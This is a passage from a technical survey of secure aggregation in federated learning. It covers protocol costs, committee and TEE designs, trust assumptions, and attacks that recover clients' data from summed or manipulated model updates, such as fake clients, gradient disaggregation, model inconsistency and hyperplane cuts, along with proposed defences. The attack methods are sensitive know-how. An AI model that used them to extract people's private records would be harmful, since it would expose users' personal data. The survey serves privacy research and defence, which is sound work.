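In the 2017 protocol, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection when there are 1,024 clients and each update has about a million 16-bit entries. Most of the increase comes from the larger modulus. The rest is keys and pieces of secrets, whose size depends on the number of clients and not on the size of the update. With 16,384 clients, the factor is 3.62 for a million entries and 1.98 for 17 million.

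Computation is a bigger problem. Each client must generate a full-length mask for every other client, and the server must regenerate the masks of every client that drops out. The table shows running times for updates of 100,000 entries on a single processor thread, excluding the signatures and the fourth step.

| Clients | Each client | Server, no dropouts | Server, 10% dropouts | Server, 30% dropouts |
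|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.8 s | 2 s | 62 s | 143 s |
| 1,000 | 1.7 s | 5 s | 181 s | 414 s |

With 1,000 clients and 10% dropouts, the server has to regenerate 90,000 masks, one for each pair of a missing and a surviving client. With no dropouts, it needs only the 1,000 second masks. With 1,000 clients, masking the update takes about 1.4 of each client's 1.7 seconds, and this time grows in proportion to the update's size. For a model with 11.7 million parameters, masking would take more than two and a half minutes on the same workstation, and probably longer on a phone.

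### Fewer partners per client

The masks cancel even if each client shares them with only some of the others, but the server must not be able to split the clients into separate groups. If four clients shared masks only in the pairs 1–2 and 3–4, the masks of clients 1 and 2 would cancel, and the server would learn the sum of just those two clients' updates. Bonawitz and colleagues recognised in 2017 that clients could share masks with only some of the others, but they warned that a malicious server could split the network by choosing which clients to declare missing.

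Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues (2020) showed in *Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* that the number of partners each client needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of clients. Against an honest-but-curious server, a billion clients can take part with the same overhead per client as a thousand in the 2017 protocol. If the server may cheat but passes on the clients' keys honestly at the start, each of 10,000 clients needs to communicate with only about 300 others (3%). Each client is then guaranteed that the server has added its update to at least 5,000 others, even if 5% of the clients collude with the server and another 5% drop out. Bell and colleagues also used the protocol to build a cryptographic shuffler, so clients in the shuffle model no longer need to trust an intermediary.

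### One message per client

All of these protocols require clients to wait for one another, because no client can prepare its masks until it knows its partners. If clients become available at a rate of ten per second, a cohort of 10,000 takes more than 15 minutes to assemble, and the first clients may have left by then. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues at Google, 2024) presents a protocol in which each client sends one message whenever it is ready.

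A small committee, which could be 100 phones or a few independent servers, takes over removing the masks. The committee creates a public key in advance. Each client then encrypts its update with a fresh secret key, encrypts that key with the committee's public key, and sends both ciphertexts to the server.

Suppose the three clients pick the keys 51, 9 and 88 and add them to their values. They send 63, 39 and 13, which add up to 15 modulo 100. The server also adds up the encrypted keys, which the encryption scheme lets it do without reading them. The committee decrypts only this total, which is 148, or 48 modulo 100. The server subtracts 48 from 15 and gets 67. In the real scheme, the key is a list of a few thousand numbers, however long the update is, so the committee's work doesn't depend on the size of the model.

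This design needs two further safeguards. The first protects against a malicious client that can see what the server receives. Because encrypted keys can be added and subtracted, such a client could combine the others' encrypted keys so that everything cancels except one victim's key, which the committee would then decrypt. Each client must therefore prove that it knows the key it has encrypted, without revealing it. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) found a gap in this part of the original security argument and showed that these proofs need a stronger property than the argument had assumed.

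A malicious server might ask the committee to decrypt a single client's key, or a sum that includes one client several times. To prevent this, a group of verifiers, who can be the same people as the committee, uses a public record to check how many contributions there are and that the server has counted each at most once. In *Willow*, the total work of checking grows with the number of clients. Hafezi and colleagues replaced this check with one short proof, which for eight million clients is under 60 KB and takes less than a second to verify.

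The upload in *Willow* is 494 KB for 100,000 entries and 38 MB for ten million. The main overhead is on the server, which takes up to 0.4 seconds to check each client's proof. That is more than 100 times as long as the server takes per client in Flamingo, an earlier committee-based protocol, but the proofs can be checked in parallel. The researchers estimate that the computation for a million clients would cost less than 50 US cents.

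A committee can also add up the updates itself. In *DisAgg* (2026), each client splits its update into pieces and distributes them among a small group of other clients, who add up the pieces they receive and send partial sums to the server. Each round takes three exchanges of messages, and the security argument assumes an honest-but-curious server.

### Google's 2026 design

Google announced a new system in May 2026 that combines one-message aggregation with special hardware. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, explain that Google had already deployed two generations of secure aggregation, but phones had to stay online through several rounds, which limited its use. In the new system, as in *Willow*, each phone sends one encrypted message, and small committees of phones help decrypt only the total, with random noise added for differential privacy.

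The server's part of the protocol runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that hides data from the machine's operator. A TEE can also prove which program it is running, so phones can check that the server uses the code Google has published.

Google combined cryptography with a trusted execution environment (TEE) because each makes up for a weakness of the other. Researchers regularly find ways to extract data from TEEs, for example by observing how a program uses memory. Someone who broke into this TEE would find only encrypted contributions and the noisy total. The cryptography relies on the server following certain rules, and the TEE provides evidence that it does.

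Google announced the system for usage statistics, not for training on gradients. Its first use is in SafetyCore, an Android service that supports safety features such as warnings about unwanted content. Developers there want to know how often the classifiers on people's phones are right. These statistics usually need far fewer numbers than a model update, which can have millions of entries, so the deployment gives little evidence of the system's overhead in training.

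### Who has to be honest

All of these protocols assume that enough of the participants are honest. In the 2017 protocol, that means enough of the whole cohort, as the calculation of t showed. *Willow* allows any number of contributing clients to be corrupt, but more than half of the committee must be honest. The choice of committee is therefore critical, because a server that fills it with its own devices can decrypt any client's key. Bell-Clark and colleagues do not specify how to choose it. Flamingo selects its committee using public randomness that the server does not control.

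Clients also need a trustworthy source of one another's identities. In the first step of the 2017 protocol, the server passes on everyone's public keys. A malicious server could replace them all with keys of its own. Client 1 would then believe it was sharing masks with clients 2 and 3, but the server would know both masks, 41 and 77, and would also receive all the pieces of client 1's second mask. It could remove all the masks from client 1's message and recover its value, 12. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this with a directory where clients register their own public keys, or else assume that the server is honest in the first step. *Willow* needs such a directory only for the committee and the verifiers, which is much easier to maintain than one for millions of phones.

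A directory shows that a key belongs to a registered device, but not that a real person owns the device. If the server's operator registers clients 2 and 3 itself and has them submit zeros, the sum of the three values is 12, which is client 1's value. The fake clients can also submit ordinary-looking values, because the operator knows them and can subtract them from the sum. The attack does not break the cryptography, since the operator still learns only the sum from the protocol, but that sum includes only one real person's data.

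The same attack works on a cohort of any size. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* shows that a server needs only one fewer fake client than there are clients in the cohort. For a cohort of 100 drawn from a million users, that is 99 devices, or about 0.01% of the users. The server usually decides which clients take part in each round, so it can put all of its fake clients into the same round as the target and behave normally in the others. Google researchers once added 189 simulated devices to the training of Google's keyboard for a study, so adding fake clients is possible in practice. A few colluding employees might be enough, because a change to a company's code often needs approval from only two or three people.

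Random selection would make the attack much harder. If 1% of all registered devices were fake and the server could not influence the selection, the chance that the other 99 members of a client's cohort were all fake would be about 1 in 10¹⁹⁸. But the client would need evidence that the selection was random, and there would have to be a limit on how many devices the operator could register. The verifiers in *Willow* do not solve this problem, because they count contributions but cannot tell which are genuine. Bell-Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest differential privacy as a mitigation. The paper on the fake-client attack concludes that people should take part only if they trust the server, or if their own device adds enough noise to protect them on its own.

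The server has to trust the clients too, because it cannot see individual updates. It cannot clip them, so it relies on each client to clip its own, and it cannot detect a client that sends double its real values. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues estimated that even one proof that a client's values were within the agreed range would require more resources than the whole protocol.

### What the protocol does not promise

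Secure aggregation hides everything about the individual updates except what their sum reveals, and it does not limit what the sum can reveal. If a keyboard model's gradient shows which words people typed, the server still learns that someone in the cohort typed a particular word, though not who. The guarantee also does not cover how clients' updates are produced. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) point out in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that these protocols assume the server has no influence over the clients' inputs, but in federated learning the server sends each client the model it uses to compute its update.

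## What the sum reveals when everyone follows the protocol

Suppose the masks cancel, the server sends everyone the real model, and every member of the cohort is a real client. The server then learns one correct sum per round, and each client can work out almost the same sum from the models it receives. How much of one client's data can the server or another client still extract?

In *SRATTA*, Marchand, Loeb and colleagues (2023) test the usual argument that adding up many clients' updates protects their data. According to this argument, the sum acts like a much larger batch, which makes reconstruction harder, and if an attacker does recover an example, the sum does not show which client it came from.

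In FedSGD, the comparison with a large batch is exact. If 100 clients each send the summed gradient of 10 examples, the total is the summed gradient of one batch of 1,000, which is too large for any of the attacks in the section on larger batches. Five hospitals with batches of 10 get much less protection, because their total covers only 50 examples, few enough for the peeling attack if the network begins with a fully connected layer. The comparison is looser in FedAvg, because the clients' models diverge before the server adds up their changes.

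### Sentences recovered by another client

Shrikanth and colleagues test the large-batch view on text with an attack run by a client. The attacker takes the difference between two successive models and subtracts its own contribution, as the first section describes. Secure aggregation restricts only what the server sees, so it makes no difference to this attacker.

Earlier attacks on text, such as *DAGER*, stop working when the number of tokens in the sum reaches the model's hidden dimension. Four clients with 32 sentences of 16 tokens each already have 2,048 tokens between them, while Pythia-160M, the small language model in most of the tests, has a hidden dimension of 768. The attack gets past this limit in four steps:

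1. The attacker lists the tokens that the clients used. Pythia has separate tables for reading tokens and for predicting them, and only the rows of tokens in the clients' text have a gradient in the first table. In one test, this gave 866 of the 921 tokens and no false ones.
2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens. The gradient row for a token in the second table is largely a sum of the model's internal states just before that token appeared. The attacker can run "the test came back" through its own copy of the model and see which rows point in a similar direction to the resulting state. If the row for "positive" does, a client's sentence probably continued that way. The model's own sense of which words are likely to follow also counts, with a small weight.
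3. It checks whether each candidate's gradient is present in the sum at a consistent scale.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and starts again.

The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences. Seven further passes found another 49, because each subtraction exposed sentences that the others had obscured. The attack recovered nothing without the comparison of directions in the second step, and 48 sentences without the model's estimates of which words were likely.

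The attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from sums with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Recovery was much lower on larger sums. The attack recovered only 48 of 512 email sentences of 16 tokens each, which together have almost 11 times as many tokens as Pythia-160M's hidden dimension. Three earlier attacks recovered no sentence exactly in any setting. For *DAGER*, this is partly because of the scoring. The last token of a sentence does not affect the gradients *DAGER* uses, and a sentence missing only its last token counts as a failure.

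The results support the large-batch view in one respect, since recovery falls towards zero as the total number of sentences grows. The method can separate tokens only if the first feed-forward layer has at least as many neurons as there are distinct tokens, and common words blend the contexts of many sentences. The total mattered much more than how many clients the sentences came from. On film-review sentences of at most eight tokens, the attack recovered 43.2% with 64 clients holding eight sentences each, and 40.8% with four clients holding 128 each.

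The attack also depends on the type of model. Pythia and GPT-J run the attention and feed-forward parts of each block side by side, so the input to the first feed-forward layer at each position depends only on the token there. Many other language models run the two parts one after the other, so Shrikanth and colleagues had to use a reduced version of the attack on them. On GPT-2, the reduced version accepted 57 sentences across 12 tests, 38 of them correct, and found nothing in sums of 512 sentences. On Mistral-7B, it recovered seven of 32 short film-review sentences.

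Clipping did not affect this attack because the attacker already estimates a scale for each sentence in the third step. Noise stopped the attack at every level tested because that step also requires a very close match. The default tolerance is 0.005, so a little noise is enough to make the attacker reject a true sentence. Shrikanth and colleagues did not test a version with looser tolerances.

Recovery also fell to zero when the server used FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the summed gradient before updating the model. In the first round, this leaves little more than the signs of the entries. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for this optimiser might still work. Recovery was the same across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps.

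Hiding who wrote a sentence does little to protect the author if the sentence names them. The attack recovered verbatim lines containing names and telephone numbers from one summed update over 128 sentences of company email.

### Label totals

The server can also estimate from the sum how many examples of each class the cohort holds. The last layer's summed bias gradient for a class is the total of the predicted probabilities for that class, minus the number of examples in it. Suppose a cohort has 1,000 examples in three classes, and an untrained model gives each class a probability of about a third, so the probabilities for each class total about 333. If the summed bias gradients are −167, 33 and 133, the server subtracts each from 333 and gets 500, 300 and 200 examples.

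These are totals for the cohort and don't link any label to a client. *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) recovers each client's own labels with 100% accuracy, but only with a malicious server. The server sends every client a different model, with one altered normalisation layer, so that it knows in advance what each client's last layer will receive. The result does not apply to a server that follows the protocol, although it is sometimes presented as label leakage from summed gradients.

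### Grouping examples by client

The usual claim that recovered examples cannot be traced to a client can fail even when everyone follows the protocol. Marchand and colleagues studied small federations in which every client takes part in every round of FedAvg, as hospitals or companies might. The model begins with a fully connected ReLU layer, and the attacker, who can be the server or a client, sees only the combined model after each round.

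The attacker first applies the division from the first section to every neuron's change over a round. The result is a single example if only one activated the neuron, and a blend if several did. The attacker tells these apart using a known property of the data. For instance, pixel brightnesses are multiples of 1/255, and blended values almost never are. The attacker then works out which combination of recovered examples explains the changes at other neurons.

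The grouping works because a client can change a neuron only if one of its examples activates it. Suppose a neuron's change over a round contains examples A, B and C, but only A activates the neuron at the start of the round. A client without A would get no gradient for that neuron at its first step, so its copy of the neuron would stay the same for the whole round, and B and C could never activate it. All three examples must therefore belong to the same client. The attacker groups them, repeats this for other neurons and rounds, and merges groups that share an example.

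Grouping examples by client requires at least two local steps. With one step, the sum is the gradient of one large batch and holds no information about which client had which example. Longer local training hides examples from a gradient-matching attack, but it also creates the information that links examples from the same client.

Marchand and colleagues tested the attack on five clients with 100 examples each. The attacker saw 20 training runs, as it would if the clients were trying out learning rates. They also tested a defence in which a client resets a neuron to its starting value before sending the update if too few of the client's examples activated that neuron.

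| Data | Recovered, no defence | Reset at one example or fewer | Reset at four or fewer | Neurons reset at four or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 18.0% |
| DNA sequences | 51.6% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 47.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 14.9% |
| Breast cancer records | 27.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 25.7% |

The grouping scored about 0.84 for the recovered CIFAR-10 images and 0.45 for the DNA sequences, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Unlike ordinary clustering, the method worked reasonably well even when the clients' data looked alike.

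The attack groups records by source without identifying the sources. But someone who knows which hospital one patient went to can infer that every record in that patient's group came from there.

The defence changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point, although the CIFAR-10 model was only 26% accurate to begin with. Marchand and colleagues have no proof that the defence holds, and they acknowledge that it might suppress under-represented examples, which tend to activate neurons that no other example activates.

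### Combining many rounds

When only some clients take part in each round, comparing the sums from different rounds reveals more than any single sum. Suppose the three clients from the previous section have values 12, 30 and 25, and two of them take part each time.

| Round | Clients taking part | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 42 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 55 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 37 |

If the values stay the same, the server can recover client 1's value, 12, by adding the first and third sums, subtracting the second and halving the result, even though secure aggregation worked correctly in all three rounds.

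Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Disaggregation*, showed that the server can recover individual clients' updates from the sums without a list of who took part in which round. It only needs rough counts of how often each client took part, such as "three times in rounds 1 to 5", which federated learning systems may collect to check that training does not drain people's batteries. Each client's attendance is a list with a one for each round it joined and a zero for each round it missed. Every parameter of the model gives a column of sums over the rounds, and each column is a weighted sum of these attendance lists. When there are more rounds than clients, the columns fill only part of the space of possible lists, and few lists of ones and zeros lie in that part. The counts narrow the search further and let the server match each list to a client. Once the server has all the lists,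 it solves for the updates.

In simulations where 10% of clients took part in each round and the server had a count for every ten rounds, the attack failed when the number of rounds equalled the number of clients. With twice as many rounds as clients, it recovered every list, both for 256 clients after 512 rounds and for 1,024 clients after 2,048 rounds. Larger cohorts made the search slower. With 40% of 1,024 clients in each round, the attack failed even after 5,120 rounds and an hour of computation per client.

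The separated updates are much easier to invert than their sum. In a test with one image per client, gradient matching scored 36.5 dB on a single client's gradient, 13.9 dB on the sum of four and 6.1 dB on the sum of 32. After disaggregation, the reconstructions were as good as those from a single client's gradient.

However, these results assume that each client sends the same or nearly the same update every time. In the main tests, the server achieved this by repeatedly sending out the same model instead of updating it, which breaks the protocol. Lam and colleagues also tested a server that trained normally, with 100 clients and 200 rounds. The share of attendance lists it recovered depended on how many local steps each client took.

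| Local steps per round | Attendance lists recovered |
|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | 100% |
| 32 | 30–52% |
| 64 or more | 0% |

These results are for a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.01, the attack typically failed even with little local training, because the model, and so the updates, changed too much between rounds. An honest-but-curious server is therefore most dangerous when the model changes slowly, for example near the end of training. Hiding the counts does not help if the server already knows who uploaded in each round.

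A server can infer one property of a client's data without recovering the client's whole update. If an update's score is a fixed weighted sum of its entries, the score of the summed update equals the sum of the clients' scores, so the server has to solve for only one number per client. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) uses this to infer whether a particular client trained on a particular record. Separating a few such scores by client gave more accurate answers than separating the entire update.

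### Restricting who trains together

Lam and colleagues suggest adding noise to the updates, applying differential privacy to the device statistics or collecting fewer of them. Another response is to control how the server forms cohorts. In *Securing Secure Aggregation*, Ali and colleagues argue that protocols designed to protect a single round can leak a great deal over many rounds. *Multi-Round Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, by the same group, reports that random client selection exposes individual models after a number of rounds proportional to the number of clients. This is consistent with the algebra, in which each round supplies one equation and each client is one unknown.

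Their stricter goal, as *On Multi-Round Privacy in Federated Learning* summarises it, is that the server must not be able to reconstruct any client's model from the sums of any number of rounds. They meet it by selecting clients in a structured way. Fixed pairs illustrate the principle. If clients 1 and 2 always take part together or not at all, every sum contains either both of their values or neither. The server can learn that the two values add up to 42, but it cannot work out from further rounds that they are 12 and 30.

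Fixed groups limit what the server can learn, but their size sets the long-term level of protection. If the server divides 1,000 clients into groups of 10 and trains with 10 groups at a time, each sum covers 100 clients. Over many rounds, however, the server can work out the total of each group, which leaves a client only nine others to hide among. Groups also make training less flexible, because if one phone in a group is offline, the other nine have to wait.

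Full participation in every round avoids the problem, and it is practical for a few companies. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) relies on it. A participant can discover that someone in the federation used a certain sample, but cannot tell which company, as long as all of them take part in every round. If one of ten companies misses a round, the difference between that round's sum and the next round's is roughly that company's update. Full participation does not prevent the grouping attack of Marchand and colleagues, who assumed full participation in their tests.

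### Testing for one update

An attacker who already has two candidates for a client's update may only want to know which one the client sent. Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, treat the other clients' updates as noise that hides the target's, and ask how well it does so in a single round. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent updates approximately follows a bell curve, so the calculation resembles the one for deliberately added Gaussian noise. What matters is the distance between the two candidates, x and x′, relative to the spread of the other updates:

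Δ = √((x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the other clients' sum, which describes how much it varies in each direction.

Ngo and colleagues considered a case in which 20 other clients send updates whose entries are independent and uniformly distributed between −½ and ½. The two candidates that are easiest to tell apart differ by 1 in every entry, so with d entries Δ is √(12d/20). The table shows how often the server would recognise the right candidate with a 1% false alarm rate.

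| Entries in the update | Δ | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 55% |
| 20 | 3.5 | 87% |
| 40 | 4.9 | 99.5% |

Each extra entry in an update gives the server more evidence about the target, while the number of clients hiding the target stays the same. A thousand clients hide an update with 2,000 entries no better than 20 clients hide one with 40. Real models have far more parameters than there are clients, but the entries of an update are correlated, so the number of entries overstates the amount of independent evidence.

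Ngo and colleagues therefore also tested updates from FedAvg on census records and handwritten digits. The server estimated the spread from sample updates, and both kinds of error could be small. They conclude that secure aggregation needs added noise. Their analysis assumes that clients' updates are independent, which favours privacy, but ignores the rounding in real protocols, which can add a little protection. The two candidates are also the easiest pair to distinguish, so the result shows that the protocol cannot guarantee strong privacy for every client, but is weaker evidence about a typical client. A server also cannot run the test without candidates.

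### Average leakage and the unusual client

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, reached a more favourable conclusion by measuring something else. They calculated the mutual information between one client's update and the sum, which is the average number of bits that the sum reveals about the update. For one round of FedSGD with N clients and batches of B, it is at most

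K·d* / ((N − 1)·B) + (d*/2) · log(N / (N − 1))

where K is a constant that depends on the distribution of the gradients, and d* is the number of independent directions in which they vary. This can be much smaller than the number of parameters. If d* is 1,000, the second term is 500 bits with two clients, 35 with 21 and 7 with 101. The leakage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, and it adds up over rounds. If some clients collude with the server, it can subtract their updates, so only the honest ones count towards N.

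Measurements followed the same pattern. With more than 20 clients and batches of 32, a round of FedSGD leaked less than 5% of the information in a client's CIFAR-10 batch. With FedAvg, a round leaked less than 0.1% of the information in the client's whole dataset of 1,000 images. Elkordy and colleagues estimated these values by training a small neural network, which can understate the leakage.

Even such small percentages can amount to a whole image's worth of information. Five per cent of the information in a batch of 32 images equals that in 1.6 images, and 0.1% of the information in 1,000 images equals that in one. The percentages do not show whether the leak contains a little information about every image or all the information about one.

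The bound also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Elkordy and colleagues show that without this assumption, there are cases where no finite ε can describe the protection. For example, if three clients' updates are zero in certain entries and a fourth client's is not, the sum in those entries is the fourth client's update, and an observer can read it directly. They consider such cases unlikely in practice because clients with similar data have gradients that vary in the same directions. In their tests on clients with different data, leakage also fell as the cohort grew.

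The sum is much more likely to expose one person's gradient when the training data is text. If one person in a cohort of 1,000 types the name of a rare medicine, the row for that name in the input table of a model like Pythia contains only that person's gradient. Adding another 9,000 people who never mention the medicine leaves the row unchanged, even though it lowers the average leakage.

Elkordy and colleagues also added noise to sums over 1,000 clients, using a simple model of handwritten digits. Strengthening the noise from ε = 5,000 to ε = 5 reduced average leakage only slightly, from 0.046% to 0.034%, while ε = 10 already pushed accuracy below 50%. However, the noise also covers the row that only one person's text affects, which the other 999 clients do not protect.

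## Servers that manipulate the model

A client computes the gradient of whichever model the server sends, so a malicious server can send one whose gradient reveals more about the client's data. Batching and secure aggregation both rely on mixing contributions together, and the server's choice of model can affect how they mix.

Suppose a batch contains the inputs (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), whose average brightnesses are 0.50 and 0.43. At a neuron where both are active, dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient returns a mixture of the two. If a neuron is active only for inputs brighter than 0.45, the second input contributes nothing to its gradients, and the division returns the first input exactly. When the server is honest, the model has a neuron that isolates one input only by chance, and this becomes less likely as the batch grows. A malicious server can make sure that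 the model has such a neuron, or it can enlarge one example's δ until the others are negligible in comparison.

Secure aggregation hides each update, but the server influences what the updates contain. If it can make 99 of 100 clients send zeros, the sum equals the hundredth client's update. This doesn't violate the protocol, because the masks cancel correctly and the server learns only the sum.

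### Different models for different clients

Pasquini and colleagues call this a model inconsistency attack, because the server sends different models to different clients in the same round. In many networks, a layer can be made to give the same output for every input. Small changes to its parameters then have no effect on the loss, so its gradient is zero. The server sends the real model to the target and a model with such a layer to everyone else.

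In FedSGD, the other clients then send zeros. In FedAvg, they return their model unchanged, so a sum over 100 clients contains 99 copies of a model the server already has and can subtract. The attack takes one round per target, requires no knowledge of anyone's data, and works equally well with ten clients or a million. It yields one client's update, which the server still has to invert, so the target's batch size and number of local steps still matter.

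The other clients could notice the attack, because honest training almost never produces a gradient that is zero everywhere. A second attack is much harder to detect, but it reveals only the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular photograph was in the target's batch. The server trains a detector into the target's model so that two chosen parameters receive a gradient only if the photograph is present. In the other clients' models, those parameters never receive a gradient.

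Two parameters are about 0.0007% of those in the ResNet-20 network used in the tests. Pasquini and colleagues tried 50 photographs on each of three image collections. The detector correctly reported whether a photograph was in the batch about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128, and more than 96% of the time in the worst case. It never missed a photograph that was in the batch. Its errors were false alarms caused by similar-looking images, from which the server still learns something about the batch.

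### Tying the masks to the model

As a remedy, Pasquini and colleagues propose that each client generate its masks from the model it received as well as from the seeds it shares with other clients. Two clients' masks then cancel only if both received the same model, because different models produce unrelated masks.

Suppose the target is client 1, whose value is 12, and the server has forced the values of clients 2 and 3 to zero. With the ordinary masks from the section on secure aggregation (41, 77 and 8), the three messages would be 30, 67 and 15, which add up to 12 modulo 100. The table shows what happens when the masks depend on the model.

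| Client | Model received | Value | Masks | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Real | 12 | +41 and +77 | 30 |
| 2 | Altered | 0 | −63 and +8 | 45 |
| 3 | Altered | 0 | −20 and −8 | 72 |

Clients 2 and 3 have the same model, so the mask they share still cancels. The masks they share with client 1 do not, so the total is 47 instead of 12. The server learns nothing about client 1 from this total because the difference of 35 is a random number to it.

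This adds no rounds of communication. Pasquini and colleagues describe it only informally and did not test it, although they expect it to also work with the protocols that handle dropouts. As an alternative, they propose that clients sign a fingerprint of the model and compare fingerprints through the server. That takes an extra round, which clients can sometimes combine with the key exchange. Both methods need a trustworthy directory of public keys.

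The remedy would also block honest training in systems that deliberately let clients start from different versions of the model so that slow devices do not hold up the rest. *Willow* would need a different check because its clients share no masks with one another. For example, its verifiers could count only contributions that carry the same model fingerprint. The remedy does not protect against a server that sends the same harmful model to everyone or fills the cohort with fake clients.

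### Altered layers and enlarged gradients

Several earlier attacks used control of the model to separate the examples in a large batch. Fowl and colleagues' *Robbing the Fed* (2021) adds a layer at the front of the network that sorts images by a property such as brightness. As Shi and colleagues explain, the difference between the gradients of neighbouring neurons then often reveals a single image. To do this, the server has to change the architecture and know roughly how the property is distributed.

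The attack in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty* (Boenisch et al., 2021) leaves the architecture unchanged and sets the weights of an existing layer so that few examples activate each neuron. The "fishing" attack (Wen et al., 2022) enlarges one example's gradient until it dominates the batch, and recovers one image at a time. LOKI (2024) makes each client respond through a different part of the network, so their contributions remain separable after secure aggregation.

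### Recovering whole batches

Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) proved in *Cutting Through Privacy* why attacks that try to isolate examples with a single threshold stop working on large batches. A neuron's threshold divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. This boundary can separate one example from all the others only if that example lies on the outer edge of the data. For random data with a fixed number of features, the share of examples on the edge shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. Tables of records, which often have few features, are therefore harder to attack this way than images.

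Their own attack moves the cuts over several rounds. If two neighbouring cuts give the same gradient, no example lies between them. If the gradients differ, the difference comes only from the examples in between, and the server narrows the gap in later rounds until only one example lies between the cuts. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the batch size.

The server controls the parameters and chooses which clients take part, but does not control the architecture. It knows the range of each feature but nothing else about the data. In every round, each client sends one gradient computed over its entire dataset. The table compares this attack with that of Boenisch and colleagues by the share of 4,096 phone motion-sensor records each recovered from a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer.

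| Rounds | Hyperplane attack | Boenisch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| 5 | 32.1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 70.6% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 94.5% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 2.2% |

The attack recovered whole batches of up to 1,024 photographs in ten rounds. It also recovered 98.5% of 512 small photographs in five rounds from a network with three convolutional layers. But it recovers very little in a single round. On those 512 photographs, it recovered 0.7% in the first round, while the older attack recovered 6.7%. The attack therefore suits federations where the same clients take part repeatedly with the same data, such as hospitals. Pasquini and colleagues note that in very large deployments most phones take part only once, although a malicious server can select the same phone again.

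Diana and colleagues expect the attack to also work under secure aggregation, given enough rounds, because the server can send the same altered model to every client. The server would recover records from the whole cohort without learning whose they are. Tying the masks to the model would not help, since every client receives the same one.

The hyperplane attack stops narrowing a gap at a distance the server chooses in advance, so it blends two records that are closer together than that. A blend of two photographs is easy to spot, but a blend of two rows of numbers looks like another row. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added a check in which the server examines each gap again in the next round, with new random weights in the last layer. If the gap holds one record, its contribution changes in size but keeps its direction. If the gap holds two, their proportions change,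 and the direction almost certainly changes too.

The assumptions are much the same, and clients again apply the server's parameters without checking them. The verifiable attack recovered all 2,048 of a client's census records within 11 rounds, confirmed them in the twelfth and produced no false ones. It also recovered each person's income, which the model was learning to predict. The 2025 attack needed 20 rounds even when the researchers gave it the ideal stopping distance. After four rounds it had about 1,000 correct records mixed with about 430 false ones, and the server could not tell them apart.

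Several local steps make the verifiable attack less accurate but do not stop it. The table shows the results for a client with 1,024 records after 30 rounds of FedAvg.

| Local training per round | True records recovered | False records |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, batches of 512 | 804 | 182 |
| One pass, batches of 128 | 560 | 18 |
| Five passes, batches of 128 | 259 | 27 |

The learning rate was small, at 0.0001, so the clients' models moved little during a round. Larger steps would probably disturb the attack more.

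### Images in networks with convolutional layers

In most image networks, separating the examples gives the server only internal summaries. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns these summaries back into images. It relies on the fact that photographs compress well, with most of the values close to zero after a standard transformation. The server therefore has far fewer unknowns to find than there are pixels, and it searches for the simplest image that fits the summary. The server controls the weights and biases but not the architecture, and needs no similar data of its own.

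The table shows the average PSNR on a small four-layer convolutional network. For *Robbing the Fed*, Gong and colleagues used the network's existing layers instead of adding one.

| Batch size | ARES, CIFAR-10 | ARES, ImageNet | *Robbing the Fed*, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.3 dB | 104.9 dB | 16.6 dB |
| 64 | 90.5 dB | 90.7 dB | 15.2 dB |
| 256 | 37.1 dB | 41.6 dB | 14.9 dB |

These averages can hide large differences between images, so recovery rates are easier to interpret. Gong and colleagues calculate that the attack should recover more than 80% of a batch of 384 images with two fully connected layers of 1,024 neurons each. Measured rates differed from their predictions by 3.5% on average.

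Under secure aggregation with ten clients, ARES averaged 53.7 dB on a combined batch of 320 images and 51.9 dB on 640. In this test, the server sent each client a different model, as in LOKI, so masks tied to the model should stop this version of the attack.

### Clipping and noise against the new attacks

The papers introducing the hyperplane attack and the verifiable attack don't test them against clipping or noise, and the 2026 paper describes such evaluation as largely unexplored. However, the way the attacks work suggests how clipping and noise would affect them.

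Clipping alone probably does little against the verifiable attack. Per-example clipping scales an example's gradient by the same factor at every neuron, so the difference between two neighbouring neurons in the same round still contains only the examples between the two cuts. Clipping would disturb the hyperplane attack more, because that attack compares gradients from different rounds and the factor can change between rounds. ARES uses the ratio of weight and bias gradients, and scaling a whole update leaves that ratio unchanged.

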